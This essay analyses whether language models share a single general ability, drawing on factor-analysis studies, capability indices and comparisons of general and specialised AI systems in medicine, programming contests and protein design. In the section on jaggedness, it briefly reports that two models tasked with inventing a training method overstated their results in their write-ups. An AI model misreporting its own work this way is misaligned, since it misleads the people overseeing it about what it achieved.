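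Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who spent about 250 hours practising the recall of digits and raised the number they could recall from the usual seven or so to 68 and 82. Such gains hardly transfer to other tasks. In one experiment they cite, training people on digits did not improve their memory for letters. People with good memories for digits may also tend to have good memories for letters, but that doesn't mean that improving one will improve the other.

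Jensen himself denied that g is a psychological process, because it appears only in comparisons between people. Gignac and Szodorai think this goes too far. They point to a study in which 101 people each took nine tests on 100 occasions. Each person's scores on different abilities tended to rise and fall together from one occasion to the next, particularly for two kinds of memory, but less closely than scores vary together across people. This gives the single-cause view some support, although a good night's sleep might also raise several scores at once.

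### Language models as test-takers

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) covers 29 models, released between 2020 and early 2023, and 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors explained most of the variance: comprehension (33 percent), plain next-word prediction (31 percent) and reasoning (17 percent). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at next-word prediction, which hints that improving one ability can harm another. But the study had barely more models than tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

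Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a far larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face website, removed near-duplicates, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. They had expected to find four broad abilities beneath the general factor, as in theories of human intelligence, but the four-ability model failed and they found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

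Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, and nine drew their questions from the same large multiple-choice exam. Models can also take tests of 10,000 questions, which no person could sit through, and longer tests measure more precisely, which raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the 0.55 to 0.60 found among the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test, so the general factor is probably stronger in models. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless avoid calling it general intelligence. A model may have been trained on the material in a test, in which case its score reflects achievement, as a law student's score on the bar exam does.

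Language models also vary in size far more than human brains do, with some having a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) as others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the general factor partly reflects model size. Across 19 language and reasoning tasks, a dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance, and removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

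Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size, finds two large factors, at 41 and 36 percent, in place of the dominant one. It also stretches the scale near its ends, so that going from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. Including size does not cause the split, because a version that stretches the scale but ignores size gives almost the same result, 41 and 37 percent. Whether models seem to have one large ability or two can therefore depend on how the researcher scales the scores.

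Release dates cause a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compares how benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, a surprisingly small drop. But some benchmarks include models from as far back as 2019, which almost any test would rank below models from 2025. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate in a primary school for a similar reason: older children have bigger feet and know more words.

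Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, measured how much of the correlation between benchmark scores release dates explain. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks (one model can appear several times, with different amounts of reasoning), the first principal component accounted for 79 percent of the variance. In a factor analysis, the leading factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variance, and adjusting for release date reduced this by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60 percent. Zhu had predicted a substantial date effect, defined in advance as a fall of at least 15 points, and so reports that the prediction failed by a tenth of a point. Among models released in the same month, those that score higher on one benchmark still tend to score higher on others.

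Zhu also found that four benchmarks that imitate paid work did not form a factor of their own. But when Zhu hid one of these benchmarks and predicted its scores from the other 11, three factors gave slightly better predictions than one. When the prediction method was based on decision trees, one factor did better than three. A single factor seems to leave out a little of the information in the scores.

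Other recent studies also find that one factor dominates. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variance. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests in six domains, one factor explains 81.5 percent of the variance across 83 models. This factor remains after controlling for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which suggests that creativity in models is partly distinct from reasoning. The smaller factors are less reliable. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a second component in coding tests that separates models specialised for code from general-purpose ones, but it explains only 3.8 percent of the variance. The third and later components change depending on which models are included.

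### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer thinks that models' abilities are becoming less closely linked. He groups models by release period and measures how much of the variance in their scores the first component explains, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and coding. It explains 92 percent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 80 percent among those from the following six months. Among models released after that, when "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived, it explains only 64 percent.

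The 64 percent figure is based on only four models. With so few, the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and Krakauer accepts that parallel analysis is impossible. His firmer comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each of the first two periods, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 92 to 77 percent. He attributes this to laboratories specialising in different things. The tests may also have become too easy, since the average score rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods. When most models get nearly every question right, the remaining differences between them are small and partly due to luck, which lowers the correlations.

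Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that the remainders correlate at −0.24 on average. He infers that, beneath the general factor, more of one capability comes at the expense of another. The average does not support this inference. If five tests all correlate equally, subtracting the general factor leaves remainders that correlate at exactly −0.25 even without a trade-off, because each model's remainders must add up to zero. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. Competition maths and graduate-level science remain positively correlated, at 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlate at −0.80. That looks like a real division between hard reasoning and routine execution, but it comes from only 19 models.

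### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for most of the variation, it is tempting to give each model a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this, and Epoch AI uses it to follow the pace of progress. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who place models and benchmarks on the same scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

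- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent.

GPT-5 had an estimated capability of 2.65 in the original paper, and the older GPT-4o had 1.77. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts 79 percent for GPT-5 and 39 percent for GPT-4o.

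A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took none of the same tests, as long as other models' scores connect those tests. This is necessary because most of the table is empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. According to Epoch AI, the published index now uses 41 benchmarks and a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126, with an interval of 121 to 130, so small gaps between models may mean nothing.

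The method assumes a single score, so the index cannot prove that models have a single ability. Ho and colleagues say that capability is not really one number and that they chose the simplest statistical model to see whether it would work. It works fairly well, explaining 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than it predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that involved identifying places from pictures, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

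The formula also implies that a model with higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. This is roughly true of models but badly wrong when people are included. Most people solve nearly all of the early ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guess on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse, so a single capability number for each test-taker cannot produce both rankings.

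A version of the index from the end of August 2026 rates every test-taker separately on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. On science, the best models were above every human group. On puzzles, they had probably passed the average adult but not the experts, although this comparison predates GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. On long practical tasks, they were about level with a skilled non-specialist.

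This is more useful than a single ranking, and it predicts missing scores much better. The number four is tentative, though. Only 6 percent of the table had scores, and at first each run of the analysis produced one of two different sets of abilities. The runs produced the same set only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as other people at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four runs in ten differed from the rest on how good people are at long practical tasks.

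### One ability, or many that developers pay for?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why one dimension explains so much. It begins with a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, in which the first component accounts for about half of the variance. This is less than in most of the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied and include video, computer use and a factory-building game.

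The second component is of borderline statistical significance. Models that score highly on it are good at long practical tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the essay calls it "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies the rest, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the many abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work to improve, but developers work on them all because customers want them all.

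Benchmark scores would look much the same whether abilities were linked or independent. Suppose three developers have budgets of 50, 25 and 10, and each divides its money equally among five unrelated abilities. Their models will rank in order of budget on all five tests, and a factor analysis will find a perfect general factor. If the middle developer then moves some money from maths to coding, a small second component will appear, much like Claudiness.

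Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and practical tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Developers also spend large sums on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if one kind of training improved everything. But this specialised data might still help elsewhere. The early history of language models looks more like the deep world, because training on ordinary web text let them overtake many systems built for particular language tasks.

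One way to tell the two apart would be to test models on an unusual task that no developer has trained for. If scores on it closely followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. Epoch AI points out two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make abilities look more separate than they are.

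A training experiment would be more convincing because it would avoid the main weakness of factor analysis, which only compares models that already differ in size, age, data and budget. A developer could train copies of one model on a different skill each, then test how much each copy improved at the other skills, much like teaching people to remember digits and then testing them on letters. Abilities would probably rise partly together. Coding practice might improve logic, for example, but do little for vision.

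If the world is mostly contingent, Kelly is right that abilities are separate, but a company with enough money could still train one model to have many of them. The model would improve across many skills for as long as the money lasted, but learning one skill would do little to help it learn another.

### Jaggedness

Language models can be superhuman at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. This unevenness, called jaggedness, is a difference between a model's profile of abilities and a person's. It is compatible with the finding that models have a strong general factor, because that factor describes how models differ from each other.

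Here is an invented example:

| | Maths exam | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Typical person | 20 | 98 |

Among the three models, scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation. Model C scores highest on both tests, but it is far better than the person at maths and very bad at counting. Adding the person as a fourth test-taker changes the correlation from 1 to −0.81. The factor analysis of the models was correct, but it could not have revealed this gap between maths and counting, because it first subtracts the average score on each test.

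Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar in real models. They gave ten models, and groups of nine to eleven people, adapted versions of three psychological tests: Raven's matrices, which involve completing a pattern; a search for tokens hidden in boxes; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, so the general factor appeared here too.

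But the models found different things difficult than people did. People found the box search hard mainly because they had to remember which boxes they had opened. When they were given a written history, they made almost no mistakes. The models always had the history, and several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

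The researchers then compared which conditions each test-taker found easy or hard. The correlation between two people was typically 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as well as people matched each other, but the other eight models had correlations with people that were near zero or negative. Haznitrama and colleagues describe those eight as better where people struggle and worse where people excel, which is too strong for the models near zero, because their patterns are merely unrelated to people's. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models tested, so this kind of jaggedness may fade as models improve, although ten models and eleven people are too few to be confident.

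More recent models are still uneven in other ways. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports signs that AI was finding software vulnerabilities on a large scale. The same issue introduces EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggest that AI struggles to improve at a task through experience.

Open-ended research is another weak spot. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described an attempt to have two models invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Only a month earlier, GPT-6 Astra had worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical person.

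These are different models, so the comparison is loose. Two newer models did better at the training task, but they already knew about the human method, so we can learn little about invention from their results. My guess is that the difference lies in the feedback. In a game, a player soon learns whether a move has worked, but someone inventing a training method has to choose among countless ideas and then judge whether a slow, expensive experiment has really succeeded.

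The task is close to the unusual test that Epoch AI wanted for separating the deep world from the contingent one. The low scores could mean that inventing things is a separate ability, which would favour the contingent world, but they could equally mean that the task is very hard and both models need more of the same general ability. Two models are not enough to tell. The evidence for a separate ability would be much stronger if many models attempted the task and those with the highest index scores still did no better than the rest.

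## Do specialised systems outperform general ones?

Specialised systems outperform general ones at only some tasks. General-purpose models have overtaken specialists in programming contests and probably in answering medical questions, and they are catching up in protein design. Specialists are still far ahead at predicting protein structure, and small specialised models can beat much larger general ones at a fraction of the cost. Kelly is right that a specialist should usually win with equal resources, but the two rarely have them. His forecast that 99 percent of the AI people encountered by 2024 would be specialised looks wrong for the AI they knowingly used.

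### The trade-off argument

In his 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly offers the engineering maxim that a multi-purpose machine cannot outperform machines made for each job. He supports it with a comparison to physical work. Machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He sees no evidence that minds are an exception.

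The rule is sound for a design that already makes full use of its resources. A penknife's handle has limited room, so a bigger screwdriver leaves less room for the blade. But this compares tools of the same size. A large general-purpose machine may still outperform a small specialised one, and a design with room for improvement may get better at two jobs at once.

Goldfeder and colleagues give a fuller version of the argument. They note that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal set for any one of them. They see a similar pressure in markets, where firms that perform too badly disappear, and they expect buyers to pass over AI systems that cost too much or are too unreliable at the work that matters. Resources are also finite, so a system that concentrates on one task should get more out of them than one that divides them among many.

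Machine learning systems also face negative transfer, in which learning one task can make a network worse at another. Training adjusts the network's parameters a little after each batch of examples, and two tasks may push the same parameters in opposite directions. Some large models reduce this conflict by using only some of their parameters for each input, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as specialisation inside an apparently general system. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold. They think it highly unlikely that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will beat a specialist at either.

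The analogies are weaker than the point about resources. Rats and crows are generalists, and both have done very well. Markets reward convenience as well as peak performance, which is why most people take photographs with a phone even though a dedicated camera takes better ones. Goldfeder and colleagues also qualify the claim about proteins and laundry by allowing that the combined system might match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". That makes the claim hard to test, because they could say this of any general model that catches up. Kelly's version is easier to test because he expects the general machine to lose however it works inside.

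Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge of the subject. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. DeepMind's AlphaZero fits this description. In 2017 it used a single learning method to beat leading programs at chess, shogi and Go, but needed a separately trained network for each game.

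Goldfeder and colleagues differ from Kelly, however, in proposing "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal. A system that can quickly become an expert at anything important has a very broad ability, even if it is an expert at only a few things at a time. They accordingly recommend training methods that give a system generic knowledge before it specialises. Kelly's translator and self-driving car are finished tools that do not need to learn new tasks. To produce their specialised systems, Goldfeder and colleagues need something close to the general-purpose mind that Kelly says AIs will never have.

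Most of the history of AI before language models seems to support Kelly, but it doesn't show whether specialised systems outperform general ones, because nobody yet knew how to build a good general system. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied rules about one subject, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. These examples showed that a specialised system could beat people, but none of the systems had a serious general-purpose competitor.

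### Medical questions

Medicine was one of the first fields where specialised and general systems competed directly. Among early language models, those trained on biomedical text had a clear advantage. By 2023 one of the strongest systems was Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with further training on medical questions.

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared Google's specialised medical model, Med-PaLM 2, with OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no extra medical training. For each exam question, their program found similar questions in a training set and showed them to GPT-4 as worked examples. GPT-4 had written the reasoning in these examples itself, whereas Google had used clinicians for this job. The program then asked GPT-4 the exam question several times, shuffling the answer options each time, and combined the results.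 GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine sets of questions. On MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, it made 27 percent fewer errors than the best specialist model and became the first system to score above 90 percent.

This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of specialisation, because the two systems came from different companies and GPT-4 may have been the stronger model to start with. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* has the same problem. Most of the medical models it compared did no better than several general ones, but they also differed from those models in size and age, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless.

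*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial AI tools for doctors. *Nature Medicine* published a version with newer models in June 2026. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both tools on two standard benchmarks and on 100 questions based on real queries from doctors.

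OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, complaining, as the journal's reviewers had, that general models may have seen the benchmark questions and answers during training. This is a good objection to the benchmark results, but it applies much less to the 100 new questions. For those, three doctors judged each answer without knowing which system had written it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, thinks the general models had an advantage even on the new questions because they write more fluently. OpenEvidence did better in a later preprint, but the company helped to collect the data and paid the doctors who did the judging.

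The general models are probably better on average at this kind of question, though neither side has shown that its systems improve patients' health. An average may also be less useful to a doctor than knowing which tool suits which question. Adam Rodman, a physician who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model for a second opinion.

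### Programming contests

Programming contests allow a cleaner comparison because a computer can mark the answers. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's models. The general-purpose o1 learned to reason through problems at length before answering. A specialised version, o1-ioi, had further training on programming and a hand-built strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The newer general-purpose o3 had much more training than o1 but no hand-built contest strategy.

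o1-ioi used a more elaborate strategy than o3. Engineers split each problem into the parts that earn separate marks, and the model generated 10,000 programs for each part. Software ran these programs on test inputs, grouped those with identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. For o3, the researchers generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

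| | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600. During training, o3 had also learned some of the techniques that engineers had built by hand for its predecessor. It often wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of a fast, complicated one.

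Specialisation worked, since o1-ioi was far better than o1. But within months o3, a new general model, was almost as far ahead of o1-ioi on Codeforces as o1-ioi had been of o1. The comparison doesn't show that generality itself helps, because o3 had more training. It does suggest that a company that pays to specialise today's model may gain only a short lead.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, come closer to a fair test, because they took two general models and measured each one before and after contest training. The table gives the percentage of available marks at IOI 2025 when the model generated one solution at a time:

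| Model | Before contest training | After contest training |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano (30 billion parameters) | 21.7 | 48.5 |
| Nemotron Ultra (550 billion parameters) | 45.5 | 50.7 |

The small specialist overtook a general model about 18 times its size, a clear success for specialisation. The large model gained much less from the training, presumably because it already had more of the relevant skills.

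The training examples came from another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3 percent, higher than both specialised models trained on them. When Ficek and colleagues used examples from a better model, GLM-5.2, the large specialised model rose to 59.4 percent, still below GLM-5.2's 66.0 percent.

Ficek and colleagues also tuned the larger system specifically for IOI 2026. It scored 535.4 out of 600, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. Without that tuning, their standard method for programming contests averaged 521.72 over five later runs, with a best score of 545.8. Specialising in programming contests helped, but tuning the system for this one contest may have added nothing.

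### Protein design

In 2025 OpenAI was still building specialised models for biology, including GPT-4b micro, which it trained on protein data and described in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code.

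In the main laboratory experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code that generated suitable shapes. A specialised program, SolubleMPNN, then proposed a sequence of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) for each shape, and other specialised programs helped choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates, or 10.9 percent, bound to their targets. Eighteen of the 35 bound to the same target, while another target had only one successful candidate.

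This 11 percent success rate is hard to compare with those of specialised models. The original study of RFdiffusion, which designs protein shapes, reported higher rates, but the rate depends on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing and on what it counts as binding. Specialised models also did two of the main steps in the process that produced the 11 percent, so the result shows that a general model can do part of the work, but not that it can replace them.

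In other experiments, GPT-6.2 proposed sequences itself. It redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound. This is easier than starting from scratch, because the original antibodies already worked. For three entirely new shapes, 14 of 107 proteins bound.

The computer tests compare the two kinds of model more directly. Infobae gives the first two rows below, and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*, a Chinese news report on the same research, gives the others:

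| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | about 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole protein's structure (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

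GPT-6.2 produced the result for small molecules, and unreleased research models produced the rest. OpenAI also chose the tests and the competitors. Even so, three of these four results are hard to reconcile with a rule that general systems must lose to specialised ones.

Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*, reports that the structural biologist Martin Pačesa expects specialised models to keep an edge on most individual tasks. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that OpenAI's head of life sciences research says key stages still need specialised systems, and that some scientists suspect the language models are partly reproducing their training data. It also describes an independent test in which Anthropic's Claude models beat specialised protein models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial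 proteins. Memorisation should be less of a problem in that test, because there is presumably less data on those proteins to memorise.

### Where specialists still lead

Specialised systems most clearly outperform general ones at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of proteins without tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224, while a random path through space scored about 0.14. The specialised program OpenDDE averaged 0.938 on the same scale, though on a larger set of proteins. OpenDDE also used related protein sequences and fell to 0.438 without them, but another specialised program, ESMFold, scored 0.869 from the protein's own sequence alone.

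A general model that can use tools could run ESMFold. That would be enough for a biologist who needs a protein structure, but the specialised system would still make the prediction.

Specialised systems also dominate weather forecasting. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 percent of measures. But the conventional forecast came from a physics simulation, which is also specialised, so the result is little evidence of how a general-purpose model would do.

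Kelly's favourite example was the self-driving car. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026, but its cars continued to run on city streets.

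The crash figures offer Kelly some support because people are generalists, but they don't show that a specialist drives better than a general-purpose AI with the same sensors would. A general system might do better in situations like the freeway incidents, since recognising why police cars are blocking a road takes broader knowledge than staying in a lane.

Cost is a more common reason to choose a specialised system. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that Google's medical model MedGemma outperformed much larger general models on medical image tasks. MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version needed about one five-hundredth as much computation as the most expensive model in the comparison.

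*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes an even smaller specialised model, with 0.1 billion parameters. Trained on one hospital's data, it sorted patients' requests better than a general model 70 times its size. It also outperformed a model trained for medicine as a whole, which was still too general for this hospital's categories. The comparison was uneven, because neither of the other models had been trained on the hospital's data. But a hospital that has such data can train a tiny model on it cheaply.

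### Why training on many tasks can help

Dividing a budget among many tasks costs less than it seems to if the tasks overlap. Suppose that a general model divides its training equally among $N$ tasks, and that a fraction $s$ of what it learns from each task is useful for all the others. The share of its training that helps with any one task is then:

$$s + \frac{1-s}{N}$$

If there are 100 tasks and nothing carries over between them, 1 percent of the training helps with each one, and the general model needs 100 times a specialist's budget to match it. If half of the training on each task carries over to the others, 50.5 percent helps, and the general model needs about twice the budget. Even with a million tasks, it would need less than twice. Real skills don't overlap this evenly, and some pairs of tasks interfere with each other (negative transfer), but a large company can easily outspend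 a small specialist by a factor of two.

In this calculation the specialist still wins if the budgets are equal, though a general model could win if the specialist ran out of data. The number of medical exam questions is limited, and a model learns less each time it trains on the same ones, whereas a general model can keep learning to reason from mathematics or law.

*Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that training a model on one task can improve its performance on others. The researchers trained the general model Qwen3.5-9B on questions about the structures of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two parts of a protein touch, then tested it on ten benchmarks of spatial, graph, scientific and general reasoning. Its average score rose from 45.09 to 48.33 percent, with gains on all ten. When the training questions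 were paired with the wrong answers, the average fell slightly, so the gain didn't come merely from practising the format. A similar method improved three other models, but a fourth, from Google's Gemma family, gained nothing.

Many of the same researchers found the opposite in *Calpha*, where protein training cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4 to 70.3 percent. Both experiments started from the same model, but they changed different amounts of it, which is one likely reason the results differ. The *Calpha* training adjusted all of the model's roughly 9 billion parameters and consisted mostly of protein tasks, while the other experiment left the original parameters alone and trained a small add-on. MedGemma lies between these results, with only minor losses on general benchmarks after its medical training. The trade-off Kelly describes therefore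 exists, but its size and even its direction depend on how developers train the model.

### When a specialist should win

A specialised system is most likely to outperform a general one when there is plenty of data for its task, the task stays the same, and a good answer needs little knowledge from elsewhere. Protein structure prediction meets all three conditions. Every problem has the same kind of input and output, and biologists have built up a large public archive of solved structures. It also helps if the output is unlike text, as three-dimensional coordinates are, because language models have been trained on less of it.

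Volume and speed matter too. A hospital that sorts a million messages a year has good reason to prefer a tiny model that does only this sorting, even if a large general model would make slightly fewer mistakes. A self-driving car has to react in a fraction of a second, so its software has no time for a long chain of reasoning.

A general model should outperform a specialised one when requests vary, when data on the task is scarce, or when the answer draws on several subjects, as a second opinion on a difficult medical case often does. It also has an advantage when the user wants to change the instructions. OpenAI's researchers could tell GPT-6.2 in words which two atoms formed a bond, whereas a specialised program may need new software or further training to accept a new kind of information.

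### The 99 percent forecast

Kelly's forecast, in the passage History of Information reproduces, covers the AI people interact with "directly or indirectly". Checking it would mean deciding what counts as one interaction, then counting a representative group's encounters with specialised and general systems in 2024.

Kelly's forecast is much easier to defend because it includes systems that people use "indirectly". Specialised systems did most of the spam filtering, fraud checking, search ranking and recommendation, and people encounter them constantly without noticing. Someone who sent a chatbot ten messages in a day would have needed 990 encounters with specialised systems that day for the forecast to hold. That is possible if each post that a social network ranks counts as an encounter, but not if an hour of scrolling counts as one. Counting minutes spent would give a different answer.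 Anyone scoring the forecast would also have to decide whether products such as OpenEvidence, which uses a language model but serves a single profession, count as specialised.

On the most generous count, Kelly's forecast could have been right in 2024. It was almost certainly wrong if only direct use counts, because even modest chatbot use would exceed the 1 percent he left for general-purpose systems. Among his examples of narrow software, driving is still done by systems that do little else, but translation is now one of many things a chatbot can do.

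## How do machines solve problems differently from people?

Machines often use methods that people don't, but the differences are less consistent than Kelly's phrase "completely different from human cognition" suggests. A language model may add two numbers by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Image classifiers respond to patterns too faint for people to notice. Go programs strong enough to beat any champion can lose a huge group of stones to a trap that a novice could learn to avoid. But models also tend to take longer on the problems that people find hard, and some of the most striking differences are simply in speed and memory.

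### Outward and inward familiarity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. Turing's test measures only outward familiarity in conversation.

Both kinds of familiarity come in degrees and depend on who "us" is. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to most people than an octopus's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a system can be inwardly strange because of, among other things, its shortcuts, how much it does at once, how it checks for errors and how fast it runs. Speed fits awkwardly on that list, because a machine that follows our own method a million times faster is not what Kelly meant when he wrote of thoughts that people cannot think.

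Mistakes are better evidence of method than correct answers, which are the same for everyone. A teacher suspects copying when two exam papers share the same ten wrong answers, but not when they share the same ten right ones. Even so, two different methods can produce the same mistake, and the only direct way to compare how machines and people solve a problem is to examine their internal workings.

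### How language models add

Researchers have to look inside a model to learn how it solves a problem, because nobody wrote the procedure down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training, and that their developers don't understand most of them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, works out 36 + 59. A single artificial neuron usually does several unrelated jobs, so they built a substitute network that imitates the model using 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then followed which features drove which others on the way to the answer. They found two paths running side by side:

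1. The rough path has features for "near 36" and "near 60", which activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The exact path has features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", which activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from that answer. If the estimate had been 89, the method would have given 85. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so someone who saw only the wrong answer could not tell which method had failed.

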